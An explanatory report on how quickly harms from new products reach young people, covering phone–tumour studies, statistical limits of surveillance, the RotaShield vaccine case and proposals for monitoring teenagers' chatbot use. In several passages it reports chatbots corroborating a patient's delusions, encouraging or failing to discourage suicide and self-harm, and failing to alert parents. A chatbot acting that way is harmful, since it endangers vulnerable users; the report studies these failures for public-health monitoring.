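Hardell's team had waited until after patients were diagnosed to ask about their phone use. Patients who know where their tumour is may be more likely to remember holding the phone on that side. Feychting, Schüz and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk – COSMOS*, avoided this problem by recruiting phone users first and then following them. The BfS says the results support the view that there is no reliable evidence of a higher risk.

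A review for the WHO covered 63 papers published between 1994 and 2022. It found no higher risk of the main types of brain tumour from mobile phones, and no increase in risk with years or hours of use, according to *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*, which criticises the WHO's reviews. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer and the use of mobile phones*, a study of Spanish cancer registries, reports moderate certainty that phones do not raise the risk of brain tumours in children or adults.

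Cancer registries offer a further check, because nearly everyone now uses a phone and even a small extra risk should produce many more tumours. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* examined American data from 2000 to 2021, by which time the country had 361 million phone subscriptions. Rates of most brain tumours stayed stable in adults and adolescents, including in the parts of the head that absorb the most radiation. Benign tumours rose slightly, probably because doctors did more brain scans.

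Some scientists still disagree. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer*, argue that brain tumours take about 30 years to develop, so nearly all the patients in these studies already had a tumour growing when they began using a phone. They propose that phones might speed a tumour's growth instead of starting it. If their 30-year estimate is right, a late effect is still possible, because people who got phones in the late 1990s will reach 30 years of use only in the next few years. But a large effect on growth should already have appeared in the registries.

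The suspicion about mobile phones was probably wrong, but it took until about 2024 to show this, some 25 years after the first Hardell study. In 2011, the table could reasonably have listed phones as a finished case with an evidence lag of under ten years. Hansen and Tickner counted phones among their 32 undecided cases in 2013, so at least one of those has since moved towards being a false alarm.

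### What past delays can forecast

Forecasters often begin with a reference class of comparable past cases before considering what is special about the new one. Five earlier products have both an adoption date and a plausible evidence date. The lag from adoption to evidence was −4 years for e-cigarettes, 3 for loot boxes, 12 for social media, about 40 for tobacco marketing and 42 for leaded petrol. Counted from 2023, the median lag of 12 years would put good evidence on the emotional use of AI in 2035. The full range runs from 2019, which has already passed, to 2065.

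Removing one case at a time shows how much the median depends on each.

| Case left out | Median evidence lag | Median response lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | −3 years |
| Leaded petrol | 7.5 years | −1 year |
| Tobacco marketing | 7.5 years | −1 year |
| E-cigarettes | 26 years | −4.5 years |
| Loot boxes | 26 years | −2.5 years |
| Social media | 21.5 years | −4.5 years |

The median evidence lag ranges from 7.5 to 26 years, depending on which case is left out. The response lag varies less and stays negative whichever case is left out, so the tendency for rules to come before adjusted evidence doesn't depend on any one product.

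Social media is an unfinished case for readers who think nobody has yet shown that it harms mental health. Its evidence lag is then unknown but already at least 20 years. Dropping it would give a median of 21.5 years but ignore the time that has already passed. Counting it as "20 or more" puts the median of the five values between 20 and 40 years. Dropping unfinished cases generally makes delays look too short, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. The three worries about games have no starting date, so they can't be included even as unfinished cases.

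Five cases would support only weak conclusions even if they were a fair sample. A sixth product from the same population would be equally likely to take any of the six places in the order from fastest to slowest, so there would be a one in three chance that it was faster or slower than all five. The population's median is also uncertain. Even the full range of the five cases, −4 to 42 years, would contain it only about 94 percent of the time.

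A forecast also has to allow for the possibility that AI companies do no measurable harm, and for the three years that have already passed without good evidence. If Mazur's figures apply here, about 58 of 100 suspected products would be harmful and 42 harmless. In three of the five past cases the lag was longer than 3 years, so about 35 of the 58 harmful products would still lack evidence at this point, along with all 42 harmless ones. One of those three lags ended by year 12, so about 12 of the 35 would have evidence by then. That is 12 of the 77 products still without evidence, or a roughly 15 percent chance of good evidence of harm by 2035.

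The calculation assumes that evidence never appears against a harmless product, which the history of mobile phones contradicts. It also gives full weight to leaded petrol and tobacco marketing, which date from a time when hardly anyone was looking for the harm. If the class included only the three recent products, about 19 harmful products would remain after three years, all with evidence by year 12, and the chance would rise to 31 percent. The judgement about which old products resemble a chatbot therefore doubles the forecast, and five cases are too few to test it.

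## How quickly harm can be detected in principle

Statistics sets a minimum delay before any monitoring system can detect a harm. The minimum depends on how common the harm is, how much the product increases it, and how many young people use the product. Real systems take longer than this calculated minimum, which assumes accurate records and fair comparisons.

### When nothing has happened yet

If 1,500 teenagers try a new chatbot and none has a particular severe reaction, the true risk of that reaction could still be as high as 1 in 500. Under the rule of three, if none of n people has had an event, the highest risk that still fits the data is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to caution surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole surgery. None of the published series they checked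 included a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, but the true risk could still have been 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

If each user's risk of harm is r, the chance that one user escapes is 1 − r, and the chance that all n users escape is (1 − r)ⁿ. The rule uses the value of r that makes this chance 5 percent, which is very close to 3/n when n is more than about 30.

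By the same arithmetic, the number of users a system must cover to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case is 3 divided by the risk. The vaping lung injuries of 2019 were so rare that a survey would have needed 40,000 student vapers, about ten times as many as the national school survey had that year. Even then, one case would have shown only that the illness existed, and only if someone had recognised it.

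### How many cases a comparison needs

Most harms also happen to people who don't use the product, so researchers have to compare the rates in the two groups. If the groups are equal in size, the number of events they need is

E = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln RR)²

E is the total number of events across both groups. RR is the rate ratio, the rate among users divided by the rate among non-users, and ln is the natural logarithm. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when the product has no effect. The value 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size, known as 80 percent power.

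Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives the formula for clinical trials. The estimate of ln RR has a standard error (typical chance error) of about 2/√E. To meet both conditions, the true value of ln RR must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for E gives the formula.

A study needs the same number of events whether they are common or rare, but rare events take longer to collect. The table assumes that 10 in every 100,000 non-users have the event each year and that half the people studied use the product. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

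| Rate ratio | Events needed | Person-years needed | Cases the product causes in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 40,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 65 | 435,000 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 1.5 million | 38 |
| 1.2 | 943 | 8.6 million | 86 |
| 1.1 | 3,450 | 33 million | 164 |

A large health service that knows who uses the product could detect a doubling in risk. It could not detect a 10 percent rise within a year, because that would require records on 33 million young people, more than all the 12- to 17-year-olds in the United States. If chatbots raised the rate of a rare outcome such as suicide by a tenth, most monitoring systems would therefore miss it for years. The last column shows how many cases the product would have caused by the time a study could reliably detect the rise.

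### Small changes in an average

Loneliness and mood vary among all teenagers, so researchers compare averages instead of counting cases. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. With n people in each group, the standard error of that difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, and d must again be 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, and halving the difference to 0.05 quadruples that to about 6,270.

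Trials of AI have been small by this standard. If Fang and colleagues had split their 981 adults into just two groups and compared final scores, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. The more favourable trials of quitting social media found a benefit of roughly that size.

School surveys are large enough to detect small differences. The 2019 National Youth Tobacco Survey questioned 19,018 students, which would be enough to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations if about half of them used the product. Pupils in the same class resemble each other, which makes the effective sample somewhat smaller, but a single spring survey could still reveal a small gap between users and non-users, though not its cause.

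### Why waiting costs power

Researchers need enough non-users as well as users. If p is the share of people who use the product, the information from a study of a given size is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* gives the formula for the number of events with 1/[p(1 − p)] in place of the 4. (The wiki's text defines p as the event rate, but its worked code uses the share of people in one group.) The same substitution works for averages. The next table shows the total sample needed to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

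| Share using the product | Total sample needed | Compared with 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,700 | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 4,200 | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3,100 | Same |
| 75% | 4,200 | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 8,700 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 16,500 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 79,000 | 25 times |

The adoption date, when about half of an age group uses a product, is therefore the best time to compare users with non-users. As adoption rises further, the statistical power of the comparison falls slowly at first and then steeply. Smartphones spread from half of American teenagers to nearly all of them in about nine years, so the best period for a comparison was short.

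The best time to detect harm from chatbots in general has just passed. Ofcom found that 81 percent of British 11- to 17-year-olds use them, and at that level a study needs about 1.6 times the minimum sample. But only 12 percent of American teenagers told Pew that they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. At that level a study needs about 2.4 times the minimum, and the required sample will shrink if this kind of use spreads.

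A larger sample cannot fix every problem with comparing users and non-users once a product is widespread. When 95 percent of teenagers use it, the rest may have strict parents, little money or few friends, any of which could affect their mood. Researchers can compare heavy users with light users instead, but that requires accurate measures of use.

### False alarms

A system that watches many outcomes will often find signals (patterns strong enough to justify investigation) where there is no harm. Suppose it checks 50 outcomes every month and flags any result that chance would produce one time in 20. Even if the product has no effect, the system will produce 50 × 12 × 0.05 = 30 false signals a year on average. If the tests look for changes in either direction, about half of these will look like harm and half like benefits.

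The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent among all 600 tests, which keeps the chance of even one false signal in the year to 5 percent or less. But each result then has to be at least 3.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Detecting a doubling therefore takes about 190 events instead of 65, and waiting for those extra events delays the detection of real harm.

The simple correction is stricter than necessary when the same data are tested repeatedly, because each new look includes most of the old data. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe McPherson's calculation that ten looks at accumulating data raise a 5 percent risk of a false alarm to nearly 20 percent, compared with 40 percent for ten unrelated tests. A threshold of 1.07 percent at each look brings the overall risk back to 5 percent.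 Detecting a doubling would then take at most about 96 events.

In modern systems, analysts decide in advance how much of the 5 percent to use up at each look, a method called alpha spending. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example in which analysts look twice at illnesses after a vaccination. They compare days 1 to 28 after the injection, when they expect any harm to appear, with days 29 to 84. The second period is twice as long, so if the vaccine is harmless, each illness has a one in three chance of falling in the first period.

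The analysts first check the data after four illnesses and raise the alarm only if all four fell in the first period, which would happen by chance 1.2 percent of the time. Otherwise, they wait for three more illnesses and raise the alarm only if at least five of the seven fell in the first period. The total risk of a false alarm over both checks is 4.9 percent.

Medical records can change, however. If all four illnesses appeared to fall in the first period and a correction later moved one out of that period, chance would produce the remaining result 11 percent of the time. Silva and Maro propose setting the thresholds to allow for a stated number of such corrections.

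Another difficulty was that analysts at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that links vaccination records with diagnoses, originally had to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to look for. If a vaccine raised a risk by 20 percent, a test set to look for a 20 percent rise would raise the alarm, but one set to look for a doubling would indicate no added risk (Davis 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with a test that estimates the size of the increase from the data.

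Correcting for repeated testing can limit false signals caused by chance, but not those caused by flawed data or comparisons. The Datalink covers about 9 million people a year and updates its data weekly. Over three years it monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each and produced ten signals, according to *Active Surveillance for Adverse Events* (2011). Without correction, checking 30 outcomes every week for three years at the 5 percent level would produce about 230 false signals. Nine of the Datalink's ten signals were spurious, mostly for reasons other than chance, such as inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses and unsuitable comparison groups. The tenth led to a change in national vaccination policy.

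Changes in record-keeping can even reverse a result. When the Datalink's developers tested their system on past data, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had found. The health plans had become better at recording seizures while the new vaccine was replacing the old one. After the analysts adjusted for this trend, the new vaccine looked safer. Recorded depression among teenagers could rise in the same way if schools began screening for it just as chatbots spread.

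### What the formulas leave out

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* that research on AI and young people may repeat the mistakes of research on social media. They examined 25 reviews, chosen mainly for the online attention they had received. These reviews shaped the debate but are not necessarily the best ones. The links they reported between social media and mental health varied widely and came mostly from one-off surveys. Of the 12 systematic reviews, 11 assessed the quality of the studies they covered, but only four took it into account in their main findings.

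Their first concern is that low mood probably leads teenagers to use social media more. A larger sample does not remove this self-selection. Suppose chatbot users were 0.05 standard deviations unhappier than other teenagers before they started, and the chatbot has no effect. A study with 6,270 people in each group would still have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference, and a study with a million in each group would be almost certain to find one. Mansfield and colleagues report that links are weaker in studies that adjust for teenagers' earlier mental health.

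They also object to self-reported screen time, which is inaccurate and lumps homework together with gaming and talking to friends. Random errors hide effects. Suppose a quarter of the teenagers who report using a chatbot don't use one, and a quarter of those who report not using one do. A true difference of 0.1 standard deviations between users and non-users will look like 0.05, and the sample needed to detect it rises from 1,570 to 6,270 per group. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than others do, the errors can create a link between use and unhappiness where none exists.

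Companies have much more accurate records of use, but Mansfield and colleagues say companies rarely share these records with independent researchers, and the few collaborations tend to exclude underage users for privacy reasons. (Two of the authors were contributing, unpaid, to a research project involving Meta.) Even with access to these records, self-selection would still be a problem.

Software updates limit how long researchers can study the same product. If a company replaces its chatbot every six months, a study of one version can collect only half a person-year of data from each participant. Under the assumptions in the first table, the study would then need about 870,000 young people to detect a doubling in the rate of a rare event, and about 66 million to detect a 10 percent rise. Researchers can pool several versions, but if only half of the pooled use involves the harmful version,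 the average effect is halved, and detecting a shift in an average requires four times as many participants.

It is unclear how much updates have mattered in practice. Mansfield and colleagues cite research in which the links between adolescents' wellbeing and their use of social media and smartphones did not strengthen between 2005 and 2017, although the platforms changed greatly in those years. Chatbots are too new for a similar comparison.

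### RotaShield: under a year from licence to suspension

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. It could cause intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. American regulators licensed the vaccine on 31 August 1998, and its manufacturer suspended it ten and a half months later, on 16 July 1999.

The first hint of harm came before the vaccine was licensed. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants in the early studies had intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. With only six cases, those studies could reliably detect only an increase of roughly twelvefold or more. But three of the five vaccinated infants fell ill within about a week of a dose, so the package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and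 the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after the launch. Because officials were watching for one named illness, they avoided most of the problem of false alarms.

By 7 July 1999, the national system where doctors and parents can report suspected reactions had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. The CDC compared them with the number expected by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and the first week after each dose added up to about 29,000 infant-years. Hospital records from New York showed a normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, so 14 to 16 cases would be expected in the week after a dose. The system had received reports of 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June.

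Doctors report only some of the cases they see, so that result was less reassuring than it looked. The CDC turned to two sources that did not depend on voluntary reports. In a Californian health plan, the age-adjusted rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but this rested on a single case and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's hospitals had three cases within a week of a dose, which gave a similar rate.

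None of these results was statistically significant. The CDC still recommended postponing the vaccine, because the three sources together raised strong concern, more data would arrive within months, and the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country. In October the CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine.

*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, a later paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, confirmed the suspicion. It found that the rate of intussusception was 29 times as high as normal between 3 and 14 days after the first dose, and estimated that the vaccine would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Davis reports that more than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the vaccine was withdrawn, which implies at least 50 to 110 cases.

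Researchers could detect the harm so quickly because the risk fell within a narrow window. If the one extra case per 4,670 to 9,474 infants had been spread over the whole first year of life, it would have raised the normal rate by only about 20 to 40 percent, and researchers would have needed roughly 250 to 900 cases to detect it. They could focus on the two weeks of risk because clinics had recorded the date of each dose and X-rays could confirm the diagnosis. By contrast, nobody records when a teenager first confides in a chatbot, and loneliness has no equivalent diagnostic test and doesn't appear within a predictable two weeks.

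Detecting the rotavirus vaccine's harm quickly did not settle whether the vaccine did more harm than good. Rotavirus itself was causing about 50,000 hospital stays and 20 deaths a year among young American children, and an estimated 600,000 deaths a year worldwide.

The next two rotavirus vaccines each needed more safety evidence before they went on sale. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative reports that their trials involved more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's. For one of them, RotaTeq, the estimated rate ratio was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so even a trial of that size could not rule out a doubling of the risk.

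## What an early-warning system for young people's use of AI would need

No country has a system that could catch harm from chatbots as quickly as the CDC caught the harm from RotaShield. Parts of such a system exist in 2026, but most are incomplete, and the histories of earlier products show the effects of missing parts.

### Surveys that repeat their questions

Annual school surveys revealed the 2018 jump in teenage vaping within months, but nobody measured children's exposure to lead or cigarette advertising as it spread. For AI, Pew and Ofcom both count young chatbot users. Ofcom also reported in November 2026 that children and adults use chatbots for companionship. But the questions differ too much between surveys for their results to be compared, and only one American team has asked young people nearly the same question twice.

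Surveys that already measure mood, sleep and loneliness could fill this gap at little cost by adding two or three fixed questions, such as whether a pupil used a chatbot for company or comfort in the past week. They would need to publish results within months and update the list of named products every year, which the tobacco survey failed to do for Juul in 2018. It is too late to collect a baseline from before chatbots existed. But Pew found that most teenagers have not yet used one for emotional support or advice, so a survey that began now could still reach them before they start.

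### Reports from families, clinicians and schools

Wisconsin doctors noticed the vaping lung injuries, which were too rare for any school survey to detect. Reports of harm from social media mostly went to the companies, and outsiders learned of them from lawsuits.

The public record on AI depends heavily on the press, as with the 1,331 incidents involving children. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed news accounts of people whose mental health had worsened after they used chatbots. A later review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, counts 36 cases in that material, some developing within 48 hours and others over months. Adolescents accounted for a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. Teenagers may be more vulnerable, but journalists are also more likely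 to write about a child's death than an adult's hospital stay.

Clinicians see cases that never reach the press. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report on one patient, recommends asking patients which chatbots they use, how often, for what, and with what effect on work and relationships. But clinicians have no national system to send the answers to. A useful report to such a system would give the product, version and feature involved, the user's age, and the dates of first use and of the harm. Without the version, nobody could tell whether the company had already fixed the fault.

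### Deaths and hospital visits

Molly Russell's father had her phone, but companies took years to give the coroner data about her last months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*. British law has since changed, partly because of another 14-year-old, Julian "Jools" Sweeney, who died in April 2022. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) describes how TikTok refused to give a police officer data unless she had a court order, which she could not get because she was not investigating a serious enough offence. The final inquest hearing lasted less than half an hour. In July 2026 the High Court ordered a new inquest, partly because the first had looked too little into Julian's use of social media.

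Since 30 September 2025, coroners have been able to ask Ofcom to order an online service to preserve a dead child's data. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) lists 26 such requests in the last three months of 2025 and 93 in the first five months of 2026, and the companies complied with all of them. Only 18 coroners' districts made requests. Hertfordshire made 17, and no district made any in April or May. One death can lead to several requests, since a child may have used several services.

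The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would make the process nearly automatic. Coroners in England and Wales will have to tell Ofcom within five working days of learning that a child aged 5 to 17 has died, unless they have no duty to investigate or the child's internet use is irrelevant. The main duty was not yet in force in July 2026. Coroners will still have to work out which accounts the child had, often several on one service, and then read a potentially huge number of messages.

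The preservation orders may not cover every chatbot. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance No 46 Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (2025) limits them to services that Ofcom regulates. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* describes growing concern that some AI systems fall outside the Online Safety Act, although Ofcom thinks the Act probably already covers AI-generated content.

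Even perfect evidence about each death would not produce statistics without a standard entry on AI use in every inquest into a young person's suicide and every hospital record of self-harm, with "unknown" as one of the answers. The entry should record whether the child had discussed self-harm with a chatbot, because most children use chatbots and recording use alone would reveal little. Researchers could then compare the answers with those of living teenagers of the same age and similar mental health.

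### What company records could show

In 2020 Meta tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook, and it kept the results to itself for five years. AI companies now publish somewhat more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that the company also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent, or about 560,000 and 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The figures combine users of all ages.

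OpenAI's first report on teenagers followed on 7 October 2026. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers but reveals little about the heaviest users. If 10 million teenagers used ChatGPT, 2 percent would be 200,000.

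OpenAI also found that almost half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. The company presented this as a sign that the reminders work. But many of these teenagers would have stopped anyway, and the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with similar teenagers who saw no reminder.

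On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), based on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after OpenAI introduced its teenage version. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections had weakened. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents received no alerts. OpenAI replied that a link can take hours to become active, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

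An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's records could settle the dispute by checking when each link became active and when each alert went out. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists other figures the company has not disclosed, including how many families have linked accounts, how often the system fails to send an alert when it should, and how well it finds teenagers who gave a false age.

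Outside researchers would need the same measures from every large company, broken down by age. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) suggests several for adolescents, such as how long users take to disengage, how their time with AI compares with their time with people, and how reliably a chatbot hands a user in crisis over to a human. Saha and colleagues propose shared safety infrastructure, not yet built, that companies would fund without controlling its data or decisions.

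### Cohorts and staged releases

Twenty years after Facebook launched, the best evidence on its effects came from the fact that it happened to reach colleges at different times. Companies could create such comparisons on purpose. Instead, OpenAI began releasing its teenage version of ChatGPT worldwide on 18 August 2026 (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, 2026). Users who give an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system judges to be under 18, move to it automatically (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). If OpenAI had released it three months later in half of all towns, chosen at random, researchers could have compared them with the other half.

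*Independently testing prosocial interventions* notes that platforms already test changes intensively, but mostly in private, and publish only selected results. It cites an analysis of 20 years of online safety research in which only 2 percent of the studies were experiments on live platforms.

Felton points out that one person leaving social media differs from a whole group leaving, which is a reason to stage releases by town or school instead of by individual. Staging by individual would take 1,570 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Staging by school takes more, because pupils in the same school resemble each other. If 2 percent of the variation in mood lies between schools and each school supplies 50 pupils, the number needed roughly doubles, to about 62 schools per group. That is feasible for one feature but not for every monthly update, so staging should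 be reserved for features with an obvious risk, such as a companion that remembers a child's secrets and starts conversations. Some children in the waiting towns would borrow accounts, as Australian teenagers did after the social media ban, and this would make any effect look smaller.

Detecting harm that takes longer to appear than the time between product releases requires a cohort study, which follows the same people over time. No existing study of emotional chatbot use follows a large group of teenagers for years and measures their use from company records. A new study could recruit 11-year-olds, many of whom have not yet used a chatbot for comfort, and ask permission to link their accounts. Trials of AI products could also record harm with little extra effort. According to *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, researchers testing digital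 tools for young people already collect the scores they would need to count participants who got worse. These researchers should also examine participants who dropped out.

### Lessons from drug-safety reporting

Medicine has the most developed system of voluntary reporting. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected drug reactions, and analysts look for patterns. The system works well for severe, unusual harm that appears soon after a dose. Reports cost little and can reveal a harm nobody had thought to study.

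Most people don't report harms, which is the main weakness of a reporting system. The 15 reports of bowel blockage after RotaShield probably covered fewer than a third of the real cases, and people are probably even less likely to report a harm as private and gradual as dependence on a chatbot.

Reports of harm also don't show how many people use the product. If reports double, the product may have become more dangerous, the number of users may have doubled, or a television documentary may have prompted more people to report. The CDC could count doses of RotaShield, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many teenagers confide in chatbots each week.

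### What the law makes companies report

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring companies to report AI incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | No duty to combine or publish the reports, and a narrow definition of "serious" |
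| California's Senate Bill 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system | No public disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same events | No public disclosure |

The two American laws cover catastrophes far larger than a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with an AI companion. In the EU, reports go to different authorities depending on the system. An amendment has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also requires providers to monitor products after release, but neither it nor its code of practice sets out how to analyse the data. California's SB 243 comes closer to the problem, but its yearly counts of referrals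 to crisis services will show how often a safeguard worked but not how often it failed.

Medical devices are not monitored much better. Williams and Scurrell cite research finding that only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring them after release.

### Separating harm from use

The Stanford AI Index counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell interpret the rise as a sign that efforts to make AI safe are falling further behind its spread. But the count would have risen even if AI had become safer, provided that use or press attention grew fast enough. Mengesha and colleagues designed a method that uses public data to separate these explanations.

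Analysts begin with a question of the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity for harm], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" A vague worry such as "chatbots are hurting teenagers" can become several different questions, and analysts have to say which one they are answering when they fill in the four parts.

For each of two periods, analysts then estimate exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) and harm (the number of times the risk event happened). The best estimates come directly from an authoritative source, such as a register. Failing that, analysts combine partial sources, and if that isn't possible either, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest, or the experts cannot agree, the analysts give no estimate. They count this as a finding, since it shows which data are missing. Confidence in the final result is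 only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

Dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the trend in harm per use. If harm doubles while exposure quadruples, harm per use has halved. The trends in total harm and in harm per use together place the problem on one of four trajectories, or leave it unclassifiable.

| Trajectory | Harm per use | Exposure | Suggested response |
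|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Investigate urgently, perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue current policy |

### The self-harm case, worked through

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations in 2024, and how many in 2025, included a chatbot that encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it.

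Incident databases supplied a minimum count of cases. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Another database's count rose from 2 cases to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries from 2025 described large groups of users or chatbots.

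For a better estimate, the team started with the number of people using ChatGPT each week, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 percent of them were American. After adjusting for other chatbots' share of web traffic, the team estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million over that period. They then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent, which gives about 51,000 American users a week in January 2024.

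The estimate of harm is based on OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to difficult conversations about suicide. ChatGPT's inferred rate of undesired answers was about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, as newer models replaced older ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
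| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The result is "mitigating". There were more bad conversations, but each conversation was less likely to go badly. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the researchers gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent. They rated their confidence as medium.

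The calculation depends on OpenAI's data more than the table suggests. The team multiplied exposure by OpenAI's failure rate and applied that rate to every company's chatbots, so the fall in harm per use is just the fall in OpenAI's rate. If ChatGPT had 60 percent of users and all other chatbots had kept failing 60 percent of the time, the 2025 share would have been about 44 percent instead of 33. The classification would still be "mitigating", though less firmly. The absolute numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately hard conversations. The numbers also measure undesired responses rather than injuries.

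On the same assumptions, there were about 130,000 bad conversations in January 2024, about 650,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold since January 2024. Comparing annual totals shows only a 1.7-fold increase and misses this rise and fall. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period. A warning system would need monthly figures, which only the companies have.

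None of this is specific to young people. For teenagers, the method shows rising exposure, since the share of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice grew by almost half in 2025. But it gives no usable estimate of harm, so their case will remain "unclassifiable" until companies publish figures by age.

### Acting while the evidence is still coming in

Orben and Matias want to change the order of research and policy. They describe a cycle in which companies release products early and leave safety research to independent scientists, who lack money and data. The scientists produce good causal evidence too late, governments cannot regulate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. According to the University of Cambridge, Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety research without causal evidence, while also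 declining to fund the work that would produce it.

They would start with public registries where anyone can report harms, as people already do for polluted rivers and car crashes. They would also add information on digital technology, including AI, to existing records such as death registers. The registries would have the same weaknesses as drug-safety reports, so they would need to be paired with a count of users.

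The second part is "minimum viable evidence", the least evidence that justifies starting to test a remedy. Panels of affected people, members of the public or "science courts" of experts who make rapid assessments could set this threshold. The threshold would be lower for companies that obstruct research and keep their own safety tests secret, to give companies a reason to cooperate.

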